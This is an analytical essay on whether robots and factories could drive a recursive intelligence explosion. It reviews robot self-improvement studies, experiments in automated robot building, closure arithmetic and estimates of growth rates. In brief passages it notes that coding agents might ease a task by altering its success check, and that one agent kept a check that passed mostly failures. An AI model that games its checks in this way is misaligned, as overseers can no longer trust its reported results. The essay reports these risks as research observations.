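The time needed to build each machine does not necessarily make the process harmlessly slow. A machine that thinks a million times faster than its first ancestor could do half a million years' worth of that ancestor's thinking in six months, and it might use that time to find a much better design for the next machine. If the gain were 10% in the first generation, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on, twenty generations would still take 14 years, but capability would rise about 730,000-fold instead of 6.7-fold. Almost anyone would call that an explosion, although capability would be finite at every date. The argument is weakest in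 assuming that such large improvements could come from thought and simulation, with only one physical test every six months.

Building time might also change. Better robots should work faster, and several copies of a robot can build one successor together. On the other hand, better machines are often more complicated and so take longer to build. The next table keeps the gain at 10% a generation and includes the design time:

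| Time to build each generation | Twenty generations | 49 generations (a hundredfold gain) | Infinitely many |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 years | 4 years | 4 years |
| Six months at first, falling by 10% each time | 8.4 years | 9 years | 9 years |
| The same, but never less than a month | 8.4 years | 10.8 years | Never |
| Always six months | 14 years | 28.5 years | Never |
| Six months at first, rising by 10% each time | 33 years | 533 years | Never |

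If building time keeps falling by a fixed percentage, the original conclusion holds again, and infinitely many generations fit into nine years. Building time can't fall forever, because glue takes time to set and a wear test on a bearing lasts as long as the bearing takes to wear. But a minimum of one month delays the hundredfold gain by less than two years. Once building time reaches that minimum, there are twelve generations a year, and capability more than triples annually.

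The last row should worry anyone who expects an explosion. Each robot is 10% better than its maker, so the proportionality thesis holds at every step. But each also takes 10% longer to build, and the two effects cancel. Once the design time is negligible, capability increases by the same amount every year, about a fifth of what the first robot's makers could do. This is the linear progress that Chollet described.

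## Robots that improve how they learn

A robot that keeps its old body can't improve its hands, but it avoids the building time that slows every generation in the embodied argument. It can test a new control program minutes after receiving it, and if it finds a better way to learn one task, it can use the same method on the next. Laboratories can already study this kind of self-improvement because they don't have to build a new robot each time.

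Luo, Bai and colleagues reviewed this research in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (October 2026). They call a system recursively self-improving only if it improves both its behaviour and the process that improves its behaviour. They leave out robots that redesign their own bodies, and most of the studies they cover involve robot arms handling objects.

### An arm that keeps missing the same grasp

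Suppose a robot arm keeps missing the same grasp. Luo and colleagues use this example to show that one failure can have several causes, each of which calls for a fix in a different place:

| What is wrong | Where the fix goes | The fix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The arm never makes the movement that would save the grasp | The *policy*, a learned controller that turns camera images and other readings into motor commands | An expert demonstrates the movement and the policy learns it |
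| The arm mistakes a light touch for a firm hold | The *world model*, which predicts what will happen after an action | New contact data correct the prediction |
| The arm once recovered from this failure but kept no record of how | *External knowledge*, such as notes or saved programs | The robot saves the recovery and uses it next time |
| The arm keeps choosing the wrong kind of repair | The *learning procedure*, which determines what to practise, how to judge attempts and how to learn from them | The rules themselves change |

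A better policy, world model or saved program makes the arm better at grasping, while a better learning procedure improves how it learns to grasp and may help with later tasks too.

An improver, which can be a person, a search program or a language model, also has to revise the learning procedure. Suppose a program scores the arm's attempts and gives full marks to one in which the object was slipping. The improver identifies what slipping looks like on camera and corrects the scoring program, and an arm that practises with the corrected program learns a better grip. The learning procedure has improved, but the improver may be no better at revising it. For the process to be recursive, the improver has to remember why the correction worked, use that knowledge to write better scoring programs for failures it has never seen, and then use it to improve itself.

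### What would prove each claim

Luo and colleagues arrange the possible claims in a ladder, starting with the easiest to prove. Evidence for one claim doesn't establish the harder ones:

| Claim | Comparison that would prove it |
| --- | --- |
| Better behaviour | The robot before and after the change, on the same tasks |
| Better later learning | A new learner with and without something an earlier robot left behind, such as data or a saved skill |
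| Better learning procedure | Learners that the old and new procedures have taught |
| Better improver | Learners taught with procedures that the improver wrote before and after it learned from earlier repairs |
| An improver that improves itself | Learners taught by the improver's next version, by its present version, and by a next version made without the knowledge from earlier repairs |

The learners in each comparison have to start out the same, get the same resources and take the same final test. Otherwise a robot might do better just because it practised for longer.

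The last two claims are the two links of recursion, and they are easier to state with symbols. Let I₀ be the improver before it learns from earlier repairs and I₁ the improver afterwards. I₁ then revises itself to produce I₂. Experimenters also have I₁ revise itself without access to what it learned, which produces a control version, I₂*. J is the success rate of a learner taught with the procedure that an improver writes for a new set of failures. The improver has become better if

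J(I₁) > J(I₀)

and it has used what it learned to improve itself if

J(I₂) > J(I₁) and J(I₂) > J(I₂*).

Here are two sets of invented results:

| Improver that wrote the procedure | No self-improvement from knowledge | Both links present |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I₀ | 60% | 60% |
| I₁ | 70% | 70% |
| I₂* (control) | 78% | 73% |
| I₂ | 78% | 78% |

Without the control, both columns would show the same rise from 60% to 70% to 78%. But in the left-hand column, the improver would have done just as well without what it had learned, so its last gain came from something else, such as extra computing power. A related test for software compared the Darwin Gödel Machine with a fixed improver.

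### What robots have learned so far

RoboCat is a general-purpose policy for robot arms. A version of it is adapted to a new task using demonstrations, then practices the task itself. Its attempts become training data for the next general policy. The experiments used real arms, and people counted the successes in the final tests. Luo and colleagues treat this as evidence that later learning improves, because practice by one version helps the next one learn. But the training method stayed fixed, and the study completed only one cycle of practice and retraining.

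RECAP trains a robot's policy on the robot's work after deployment and on people's corrections. It estimates how much better each action was than what the policy would usually have done, and uses that estimate in training. On real robots that folded laundry and made espresso, this more than doubled the amount of work done and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with supervised training of the same starting policy. The robots' behaviour improved, but the learning method again did not change.

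An experiment with a system called PLD shows that policies that perform a task equally well can differ in how useful their recordings are for training other policies. Two specialist policies learned to pick up a cube, and both succeeded every time after two hours of practice on a real robot. Each then supplied 200 recordings of successful attempts to train a separate generalist. One generalist succeeded in 30 of 30 trials and the other in 16 of 30. The better set of recordings included recoveries from awkward positions that the generalist tended to get into, and the other set didn't. An intelligence explosion requires systems to get better at producing successors, and in this experiment the specialists' own success rates didn't predict how well the generalists trained on their recordings would perform.

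A system called RLER changed part of the learning procedure by updating, between rounds of training, the model that judged whether an attempt had succeeded. On two tasks with real robot arms, success rose from 64% to 84% and from 60% to 86%. Keeping the same judge throughout gave results 8 to 12 percentage points lower, so the fixed procedure would also have improved the robot, but by less.

### Letting language models run the laboratory

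Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ENPIRE*, handed much of the research to coding agents, with up to eight two-armed robots. The process goes roughly like this:

1. With feedback from people, the agents write safety limits, a routine that resets the scene and a check that recognises success. For the check, they get a few minutes of recorded successes and failures.
2. The researchers freeze these tools, so the agents can't make the task easier by changing the check.
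3. The agents read research papers, change the training code, run the result on a robot and study the recordings.
4. If there are several robots, each has its own agent, and the agents copy successful methods from one another.

Xiao and colleagues report success rates of 99% on tasks such as pushing a T-shaped block into place, putting pins into 4 mm holes and cutting a zip tie. For the pins, they required 50 successes in a row. However, they count a task as a success if any of eight retries works. If the tries were independent, a policy that failed more than half of them could still score 99%. They argue that recovering from a mistake is part of being dexterous, which is reasonable, but a factory might care more about the first try.

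All three coding agents tested solved the block-pushing task in simulation. On real robots, where friction and the block's movement varied between trials, two of them failed with the same general approach of writing control rules by hand instead of training a network.

Adding robots saved time, but each robot was used less efficiently. Going from one robot to eight cut the time for block pushing from about five hours to two, and for pin insertion from over an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. Total robot time for block pushing rose from about 5 hours to 16. The agents spent more of their time reading about each other's work, so each robot stood idle for longer, and the amount of text the language models processed grew faster than the number of robots.

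It isn't obvious whether ENPIRE is an example of embodied self-improvement. Its improver is a language model with fixed weights and no body. The arrangement resembles Good's main machines and their robots. The language model needs the arms to find out whether a policy works on a real block. But if engineers replaced it with a better model, the robots would probably learn faster, even if the robots had contributed nothing to the new model. Software progress can therefore speed up robot learning without recursive self-improvement by the robots.

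### Whether the improver has improved

Luo and colleagues found controlled evidence of better behaviour, better later learning and better learning procedures in real robots. They found no physical study that isolates a gain due to recursion. The closest results for a better improver come from simulation and lack the necessary controls. The only controlled comparisons for an improver that improves itself are in digital systems. Luo and colleagues also examined fifteen robot systems whose creators use the term "recursive self-improvement" or something like it, and concluded that none establishes either a better improver or an improver that improves itself.

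Some of these and other systems do change what the improver knows or which tools it uses:

- ENPIRE's agents summarised what they had learned from inserting pins and used the summary when learning to insert a graphics card. They reached a high success rate, but nobody ran the same search without the summary.
- HARBOR, which works in simulation, redesigned the scoring for a cube-stacking task in 30 minutes instead of four hours by drawing on earlier experience. That experience came from the same task, and there was no comparison with its memory frozen.
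- PhysEvo lets an agent revise a robot's skills and also the diagnostic tools that the agent uses to revise them. A real arm succeeded in 84% of 25 trials while the revisions continued. Nobody has run the same agent with its diagnostic tools frozen, and with only 25 trials the true success rate could easily be anywhere from about 65% to 95%.

The Hyperagents system was tested with the missing kind of control, but on a simulated four-legged robot. It designed scoring rules for the robot. Over five runs, its median test score was 0.372 when it could improve its own improver, compared with 0.213 when the original improver was held fixed. This suggests that a better improver can help with a robotics problem, at least when a computer can test every candidate easily.

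The finding is negative because the comparisons are missing, so it gives little reason to think that physical recursion is impossible. But without those comparisons, nobody can cite existing robots as examples of the loop in the intelligence explosion argument. A success rate that rises from one round to the next isn't enough to demonstrate that loop, as the invented results above show.

### Why practice is harder than running tests

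A programmer can usually check a new version of a program by running tests. With a robot, a person, a sensor or another program has to judge whether an attempt succeeded, and automatic judges are often wrong. FailBench tested 13 vision-language models as judges on 2,197 real and simulated attempts. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would score 0.5. None scored above 0.60 on contact-heavy assembly tasks, which matter most for building machines.

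These errors can get into what the robot learns. Suppose a judge recognises 77% of successes and 77% of failures, and a beginner succeeds in 20 of every 100 attempts. The judge will accept about 15 of the successes and 18 of the failures. If the robot learns from everything the judge accepts, more than half of its examples will be failures. In SEAR, a study run in simulation, one agent saved a check that later passed 699 attempts, 91% of which were failures. That run ended with a success rate of 4.6%, while two similar runs without the check reached 15.5% and 23.6%.

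Every trial also uses robot time, and a person or machine has to put the objects back afterwards. More trials don't always help. Mirchandani and colleagues collected over 100 hours of data and found that adding a robot's own attempts to its training data usually brought modest gains that levelled off and sometimes reversed. A robot that mostly repeats what it can already do has little new to learn from, much like the language models that train on their own output.

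An automatic reset routine can save time, but it has to pay for itself before the task or the robot changes. Luo and colleagues express the condition as

Σ(sᵢ − mᵢ) > C₀

where C₀ is the cost of setting the routine up, sᵢ is what it saves on the i-th use, and mᵢ is the cost of maintaining it for that use. If a routine takes 40 hours to build, saves three hours each time and needs one hour of maintenance, it breaks even after 20 uses. If somebody fits a new gripper after ten uses and the routine no longer works, half of the investment is lost.

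Grippers wear down and cameras drift out of alignment, so a robot's hardware changes slightly between the first trial and the last. Some mistakes are also permanent. A programmer can restore the previous version of a program in seconds, but restoring a robot's old policy won't repair the object it crushed or the gripper finger it bent. A software agent can therefore try thousands of bad ideas, while a robot needs limits on what it may try before anyone knows which ideas are bad.

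Practising inside a world model avoids some of these problems, as long as the model is accurate in the ways that matter for the task. PlayWorld built its model from 30 hours of a robot's play. Practice inside the model raised a real robot's success rate at folding a towel from 10% to 75%. With further practice, scores in the model kept rising while success on the real robot fell, because the policy had learned to exploit small errors in the model.

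Sometimes the model's thinking takes longer than the robot's movements. When Cai and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, control a real humanoid robot, the model spent about 90% of each run thinking, and one trial took more than an hour. Much faster thinking could therefore make such trials up to ten times shorter. ENPIRE's robots also stood idle while the agents read logs and wrote code. Faster thinking would speed up both systems considerably before the physical work became the limit.

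### A two-round experiment

Luo and colleagues propose an experiment that would test both links of recursion. It could start with an improver that writes scoring programs, since computers can screen these in simulation:

1. The improver learns from a set of earlier repairs, and the experimenters keep a copy of what it knew before.
2. The earlier and updated improvers get the same new failures, tools and budget, and each writes a learning procedure.
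3. Matched robot learners train with the two procedures, and the experimenters compare how well they do. This shows whether the improver has become better.
4. The updated improver revises itself from new repair records, once with the knowledge it acquired in the first step and once without.
5. Each of the two resulting improvers writes a learning procedure for another matched learner. The version with the knowledge has to beat both the version without it and the improver that produced them.

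The new failures must be of kinds the improver hasn't encountered before, or it might just be recalling old answers. The improver must also be unable to alter the final judge of success. The control in step 4 is easy to arrange if the knowledge is in a file that the experimenters can remove. If training has stored the knowledge in the improver's weights, removing it means going back to an earlier improver, so the two revisions no longer have the same parent. Luo and colleagues say that this case needs a different control, which nobody has yet designed.

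If simulation leaves one candidate procedure from each improver, the experiment needs four learners on real robots. Another study, of a system called FIERCE, used 300 practice attempts per learner. At that rate, each repetition of the experiment would need about 1,200 attempts. If each attempt takes two minutes, including the reset, that is 40 hours on one robot or five hours on eight. The full experiment would take longer, because this estimate leaves out the final tests and the repetitions with other kinds of failure. Even so, a laboratory with ENPIRE's eight robots could probably run it, so the missing evidence may be available soon.

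A positive result would show that the loop can work, but it would give little evidence about whether the gains stay the same size. After only two rounds, constant gains and gains that halve each round look similar, and noise in a robot experiment could easily hide the difference. Success rates also can't exceed 100%, so a longer experiment would need tasks that get harder.

### Two other ways to judge the evidence

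Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a separate review from the same month, sort evidence into four levels:

- **L0:** The robot adapts during an attempt but loses the change when the task resets.
- **L1:** It keeps the change and does better in later attempts.
- **L2:** It revises part of its own learning process and uses the revision in later learning.
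- **L3:** The revised process produces larger gains than the old one, from the same starting learner, with the same resources and independent tests.

At L2 the revision needn't be an improvement, which makes the scale useful for separating what a system can change from whether the change helps. But Han and colleagues use "improver" for the process that selects experience, judges it and updates the robot, which Luo and colleagues call the learning procedure. They write

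xₜ₊₁ = U(xₜ, Dₜ; φₜ) and φₜ₊₁ = R(φₜ, xₜ, Dₜ)

where x is what the robot has learned, φ is the learning process, D is new experience, U updates the robot and R revises the process. L3 requires the new φ to teach better than the old one. It doesn't require R to get any better. A language model that never changes could write a better scoring program, and if the robot kept using it and learned more as a result, the system could qualify for L3. On the ladder, this would count only as a better learning procedure. A robot could therefore reach the top of one scale without showing the feedback that Good's argument needs.

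*Compile Once, Run Cheap* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem: how to tell learning from luck. A coding agent writes a program for a simulated two-armed robot and repairs it if it fails. Once the program is good enough, the researchers freeze it and test it on new arrangements of objects. The agents produced seven passing programs across four of the seven tasks, and five of these were first drafts that needed no repair. On the hardest task, every attempt succeeded in 78 to 95 of 100 trials but caused 3 to 16 emergency stops, and the test allowed none.

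Repairing the previous version of a program beat writing a new one from scratch in all eight comparisons, which would happen by chance about once in 256 times. But repair beat the best of several independent drafts in only five of eight comparisons, a result chance could easily produce. Much of what looks like learning from mistakes may therefore come from trying several times and keeping the best result.

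Bai and colleagues also had the agent revise the previous version without the system's usual feedback. Most of the advantage over rewriting remained, which suggests that it came from inheriting the earlier program. Adding the feedback helped in all three comparisons, but that would happen by chance one time in eight. Bai and colleagues state that only the program improved, not the agent. Inheritance was also unusually easy here because every version ran on the same simulated robot. A successor with new hands might have to rewrite much of what it inherited.

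## Robots and factories that make robots

A robot can't try out new hands until they have been made. Since 2000, several laboratories have set up systems in which a program designs robot bodies and other machines do at least part of the building. The robots are simple, and most can do little but crawl, but the experiments show how much of the work machines can take over. They also show whether the machines that do the building get better at it, which an explosion among robots would require.

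### Crawlers from a 3D printer

Lipson and Pollack (2000), in *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms*, started with 200 simulated machines that had no parts at all. A program then repeated these steps:

1. Pick a machine, with better odds for those that crawl further.
2. Change a copy of it at random, for example by adding a bar, splitting one in two, or connecting an artificial neuron to a bar so that the bar can lengthen and shorten like a muscle.
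3. Simulate the changed copy and measure how far it moves.
4. Put it in the place of another machine, chosen at random.

The process ran for 300 to 600 generations, or about 100,000 simulated tests, and it usually took several tens of generations before any design moved. A second program then turned the chosen designs, which were only points and lines, into solid shapes. A 3D printer made each body in one piece in 12 to 22 hours, with the ball of every joint already in its socket. People then snapped in the motors.

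Lipson and Pollack built three machines this way and compared how far each one crawled with what the simulation had predicted. The real distances allow for the smaller size of the printed machines:

| Machine | Distance in simulation | Distance in reality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tetrahedron | 38.5 cm | 38.4 cm |
| Arrow | 59.6 cm | 22.5 cm |
| Pusher | 85.1 cm | 23.4 cm |

The arrow and the pusher slipped on the real floor. In simulation the pusher went more than twice as far as the tetrahedron, but in reality the tetrahedron went much farther. A program that kept breeding from the machines that went farthest in simulation would therefore have bred from the wrong one.

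Lipson and Pollack call the whole arrangement "a primitive replicating robot". This is generous, because the printer didn't make another printer, the crawlers had no sensors and couldn't build anything, and the program that designed them was no better at designing by the end. People did little of the work, but no robot moved without their part in it, and *Toward Growing Robots*, a later review, describes human help with assembly as essential.

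### The mother robot

Building and testing each candidate robot physically avoids simulation errors. In *Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development*, Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida (2015) used an ordinary industrial arm, the "mother robot", to glue together small crawlers from wooden cubes and motorised plastic ones. Each crawler's "genome" had one to five genes, each specifying how to turn the structure, which cube to add and where to glue it. The arm carried the finished crawler to a test area, where a camera measured its speed. The program kept the genomes of the fastest crawlers unchanged for the next generation and filled the remaining places with altered or combined genomes.

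They ran five experiments, each with ten generations of ten crawlers. About 96% of the builds succeeded. The average speed of the three fastest crawlers rose by between 44% and 139% from the first generation to the last. In one experiment the motor commands never changed, so the rise from 3.1 to 6.2 cm per second came entirely from better bodies.

People took every crawler apart afterwards and cleaned off the glue. In the last experiment, they also held up wobbly crawlers during construction and disabled motors that might have hit another part.

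The arm itself stayed the same throughout, and its weaknesses limited what it could build. Its gripper dropped anything heavier than 550 g, so no crawler could have more than three motorised cubes. Its workspace was 30 cm wide. It could add a cube only on top, and the structure had to stand up by itself after every step. To find out how much these limits mattered, Brodbeck and colleagues generated 1.25 million random genomes and sorted the resulting bodies by size and shape. They measured variety as

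N = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

and pᵢ is the share of bodies of type i. If the bodies are spread evenly over nine types, N is 9, and if most belong to one type, N is close to 1. With all of the arm's limits in force, N was 8.9. Without the need to stand up, it was 23.2, and without any of the limits it was 35.6.

This supports one step of the embodied argument, because it suggests that a better builder would have many more designs to choose from. But even the fastest crawler can't replace the arm as the builder, so a self-improving loop would have required the arm to build better arms.

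### The price of leaving people out

Several British and Dutch universities ran the Autonomous Robot Evolution project, which aimed to remove people entirely from the construction of robots. *Hardware Design for Autonomous Robot Evolution*, by Hale, Angus and colleagues, describes the goal as a population of robots that reproduce and evolve in the physical world. Each robot combines a plastic skeleton, printed for its particular design, with ready-made "organs" such as wheels, joints and sensors. A "head" holds the battery and the computer.

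In *Practical hardware for evolvable robots*, Angus, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) describe how a robot arm assembles these parts. The arm pushes the head into the skeleton while the skeleton is still stuck to the printer, uses the head as a handle to pull the skeleton off, clips on the organs and plugs their cables into the head. Nobody has to touch the robot, but people made the organs beforehand, and the organs include everything that is hard to make.

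Automatic assembly also restricted the robots' shape. The printer's plate was 28 cm wide and the head needed a 13 cm square in the middle, which left a margin about 7.5 cm wide where the shape could evolve. The underside had to be flat, although that is the side a ground robot needs most. Most of the evolved robots were flat rings with a few organs attached. Occasional exceptions included a robot with a wedge of plastic that let it slide round the corners of obstacles without sensing them.

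The battery is a good example of what went wrong. The engineers chose a nickel-metal hydride battery because they hoped the robots would eventually run unattended and perhaps charge themselves, and lithium batteries are harder to charge safely. But this battery couldn't supply much current, which ruled out many designs with limbs. *Practical hardware for evolvable robots* concludes that planning for ambitious goals can get in the way of realistic ones. Angus and colleagues stress that their paper is "not a presentation of a successful system for others to replicate".

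People improved the system for making robots during the project. When Hale and colleagues tested their organs in simulation, the search program used surprisingly few wheels. The clip was at a right angle to the wheel, so the wheel often collided with the skeleton and the program discarded it. The engineers moved the clip, and wheels became more common. In *Real-World Robot Evolution*, Eiben (2021) calls this "second order engineering", in which people build an evolutionary system that builds the robots. An intelligence explosion would need machines that could also do the second-order engineering, including noticing problems like the misplaced clip.

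### Robots that absorb other robots

In the experiments so far, the builder and the thing it builds are different kinds of machine. Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this in *Robot Metabolism* by making robots that grow from identical parts. They say a robot has a "metabolism" if it grows with no physical help except from robots made of the same parts, and takes in only energy and more of those parts.

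Their part is a bar called a Truss Link, which can stretch from 28 to 43 cm and has a magnet at each end. A single link can only crawl backwards and forwards. In the main demonstration, three links joined into a triangle and three into a star. The triangle absorbed the star, and the resulting flat shape crawled off a ledge and folded itself into a tetrahedron against an obstacle. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick, which made it 66.5% faster down a gentle slope. (Each step actually covered about a quarter less ground, but it took 16 seconds instead of 36.)

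This is real physical self-improvement, but a person steered the links from a keyboard, sometimes by starting a prepared sequence of movements. The folding was so hard that the team kept adjusting the course over 37 attempts while the operator learned the controls. Wyder and colleagues also ran 2,000 simulations of 20 minutes each with random commands, and none produced a tetrahedron. They argue that links acting at random would eventually form one, but the chance is probably below about 0.15% per run, so the operator contributed a great deal.

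Their last experiment comes closest to showing a builder that has become better at building. A tetrahedron with a walking stick stood on a raised platform, lowered the stick through a slot and lifted a flat arrangement of links from below. The links could then form a second tetrahedron without having to fall off a ledge. It took 61 trials to find a setup that worked, after which three out of ten attempts succeeded. The first tetrahedron could do this only because it had already grown, and the second could in principle pick up a stick and help a third. But the third would be no better than the first, so the process copies robots but does not yet improve them. People also made all the links, using over $200 of materials for each.

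### Closure

Every one of these systems would stop if people stopped contributing. A machine's *closure* is the share of the work and parts needed to make it that machines of its kind supply. This share depends on what one counts. Most of the weight of one of Lipson and Pollack's crawlers may have come out of the printer, but its motors came from a supplier. The crawlers themselves made nothing, so their closure was zero.

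Suppose that a robot takes 1,000 hours of work to make and that 100 people, who each work 2,000 hours a year, are available to make robots. By themselves they can make 200 a year. If other robots take over part of the work, the most they can make together is

H / (hW)

where H is the total number of hours the people work, W is the amount of work in one robot and h is the share of it that people still have to do:

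| Share left to people | Most robots a year | Time to reach this if output doubles every year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 200 | None |
| 10% | 2,000 | 3.3 years |
| 1% | 20,000 | 6.6 years |
| 0.1% | 200,000 | 10 years |

A fixed workforce can raise output at most tenfold if people do 10% of the work, and a hundredfold if they do 1%. Once output reaches that limit, the factory adds the same number of robots every year, however many robots are available. Going from 99% to 99.9% automation raises the limit tenfold, as much as automating the first 90% does. It is probably harder, because the remaining tasks are the ones engineers couldn't automate earlier. Human labour stops limiting output only when people do none of the work (h = 0).

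People can raise these ceilings without reducing the human share of the work to zero. If AI takes over office work, more people will be free to work in factories, and better instructions may let them finish their share in half the time. But each of these gains happens only once, and a population of machines that keeps doubling will eventually reach any fixed ceiling.

The supply of parts can also limit robot production. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that most components would not hold it back. The main exception is the high-precision reducer, a gearbox that converts a motor's fast rotation into slow, strong movement. The current supply of reducers would limit production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, which is 30 times what companies make now. If production doubled every year, it would reach that limit in about five years. Epoch AI expects suppliers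 to raise the limit as demand grows, though this would still require building factories.

Closure also helps interpret companies' statements about robots that build robots. Industrial robots have welded and moved parts for decades, including in some factories that make robots. A company might truthfully say that robots do 80% of the assembly in its factory. But if assembly is only a tenth of the work of making a robot, and people at suppliers do the rest, robots do 8% of the total work. Similarly, a claim that a chip factory runs almost without people leaves out those who build, install and repair the machines that process the chips. To calculate closure, an outsider would need to know how many hours people worked for each finished robot or chip, including hours at suppliers.

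### Three feedback loops

Robots matter to the wider argument mostly because they could make more chips, or better ones. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, distinguish three loops through which AI could improve AI:

- *Software:* AI finds better algorithms and data.
- *Chip technology:* AI designs better chips.
- *Chip production:* AI and robots build more factories, which make more chips.

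If the software loop runs alone, the result is a software intelligence explosion. Adding better chips gives an explosion in AI technology generally, and adding chip production as well gives a "full-stack" intelligence explosion.

The loops multiply each other's effects. If software gets twice as much out of each operation, each chip performs twice as many operations, and there are twice as many chips, AI has eight times as much effective computing power. The loops also relieve each other's shortages. An AI with too few chips to test its ideas could get stuck in a software-only loop, but in a full-stack loop it could make more chips.

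Better algorithms, better chip designs and greater chip production depend on physical work to very different degrees. A better algorithm can run on the same computer the same day. Existing factories may be able to make a better chip design, but each chip still takes months to make, and some designs need new machinery. Greater production requires new factories and everything needed to build them.

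In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world*, Davidson and MacAskill argue that the case for recursive self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. One good reason to think so is that adding an identical factory doubles chip output, while adding an identical researcher may well produce the same idea twice. A factory system that can copy itself completely could therefore grow exponentially without any new ideas, as long as it had land, energy and materials.

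Copying alone gives a steady rate of growth. Growth speeds up only if the factories improve enough to make each doubling shorter than the last, as in the software loop. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill consider separately whether each of the three loops would accelerate, but they call this a rough note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

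Davidson and colleagues think a software explosion would probably concentrate power in one country or company, while a full-stack explosion would spread it across many countries and industries. A company can keep an algorithm secret but can't easily control every supplier of chip-making equipment.

### Estimates of how fast robots could multiply

An *industrial explosion* is a similar process for physical production as a whole. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect it to begin after the intelligence explosion and to go more slowly. *The Industrial Explosion*, which they also call a rough note, describes three stages: people doing manual work under an AI's direction, factories that robots run alone, and nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things to order.

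For the stage that still relies on human hands, *The Industrial Explosion* estimates three gains:

| Source of the gain | Increase in physical output |
| --- | --- |
| More productive workers | About 2 times |
| Better-run organisations | About 3 times |
| More manual workers | About 2 times |
| Together | About 10 times |

Davidson and Hadshar think this could happen within a few years, but they are unsure how large the gains would be. The total is sensitive to small changes in each gain because the gains multiply. If the three gains were 1.5-fold, 2-fold and 1.5-fold, output would rise only 4.5-fold.

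David Manheim thinks this estimate may be much too low. According to a comment on *The Industrial Explosion*, he objects that it assumes a normal distribution of worker quality, with few people much better than average. If the best workers are many times better, an AI that taught everyone their methods would achieve far more. A finding by Epoch AI suggests instead that the estimate may be too high, because robot output can't rise much above its current trend until new factories open. Even excellent workers can add little where the machines already run day and night. Both objections could be right, but equipment seems more likely than worker skill to determine how fast output grows in the first years.

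*The Industrial Explosion* estimates that robots and the equipment they need could copy themselves about once a year in fully automated factories with current physical technology, if AI did all of the thinking. Epoch AI estimates that robot production currently doubles about every three years on average, though the rate varies widely between kinds of robot.

Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, gets a similar figure by another method. In Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, an interview with Fin Moorhouse, he uses input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, to estimate how fast an economy could grow if labour were free. He concludes that it could double roughly every year, even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.

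To see how such an estimate works, suppose that all factories and robots are worth 100 units and produce 150 units a year, of which 50 go on materials, energy and repairs. If the other 100 all become new factories and robots, the total doubles in a year. If people consume 60, only 40 are left to invest, and doubling takes about two years. The speed of growth therefore depends on how much of the output people invest as well as on how much the machines can produce. Binder expects competition to make it hard for anyone to hold growth down, which is plausible between rival countries but doesn't mean that they would invest everything.

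The agreement between the two estimates is less reassuring than it looks, because both assume that human labour is no longer needed (h = 0). If people still had to do 1% of the work, growth could begin at the same speed and then stop at the ceiling.

Binder defends this assumption in AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. He argues that an AI that can do every remote job can also operate a robot, which makes sense because operating a robot from a distance is a remote job. Such an AI could have replaced the person who steered the Truss Links by keyboard, which would have raised the closure of that experiment without any change to the links. But it couldn't have made the links stronger. The argument covers only the work that a good operator could do with the robots available, which may not be all the work required. Binder also says that current systems are not close to the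 kind of AI he has in mind.

The person who reposted Moorhouse's 2026 interview on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. This seems right, because an input-output table can show that an economy's machines produce enough to replace themselves within a year, but not whether anyone will succeed in automating the last few jobs.

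The estimates for the nanotechnology stage are the most speculative. Davidson and MacAskill discuss a case for doubling every week, though they accept that natural resources set limits. Growth at that rate couldn't last long, because it would turn a million robots into a trillion in 20 weeks.

Davidson and Hadshar use living things to bound how fast robots and factories could double. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that evolution needn't have found the fastest way to reproduce, just as the speed of a cheetah doesn't limit the speed of a machine. The objection is fair, but it doesn't make weekly doubling likely. Bacteria can double in less than an hour, but no living thing has to build chip factories to reproduce, as robots would.

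### Whether an economy can have a body

The work in these scenarios is spread across several places rather than done by a single robot. For example, a program designs a chip in one country, a factory in another makes it, and a laboratory elsewhere finds out why half of the chips fail. The program then corrects the design, and the factory makes the chip again. Whether this is an embodied system that improves its successors depends on how one defines embodiment.

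A system of robots and factories that make robots is embodied according to most of the broader ideas of embodiment. It senses the world through its instruments and acts on it through its machines, as Brooks wanted robots to do. It even meets Beaulieu and Kriegman's stricter standard better than any robot, because it repairs and replaces its own parts and may fail if it doesn't. But someone who thinks intelligence requires one body, with one point of view, would call this a set of tools connected to a computer.

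An economy's successors are harder to identify because, like Heylighen's Global Brain, it has no generations in the usual sense. But its parts do have successors. Engineers design each generation of chips on computers that contain earlier chips, as do the machines that make the new ones. This loop has run for decades, though research costs have risen, as Thorstad describes.

Treating the whole economy as the machine gives a new prediction only if we leave people out. If people count as part of the machine, closure is already complete, because the world economy makes everything it needs to reproduce itself, including the next generation of engineers. The embodied loop then already exists and has produced ordinary economic growth, much as Chollet would expect. Without people, closure is far from complete.

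The division of work between the software and the factories also matters. If the software could do all of the designing after seeing the test results once, the factories would be embodied in the same sense as a printer is, and their main effect would be to delay the software. If the designs depended on years of trial and error in the factory, much of the skill would be in the factory's machines, records and routines. A copy of the software alone would be a poor chip designer until it had its own factory to learn from.
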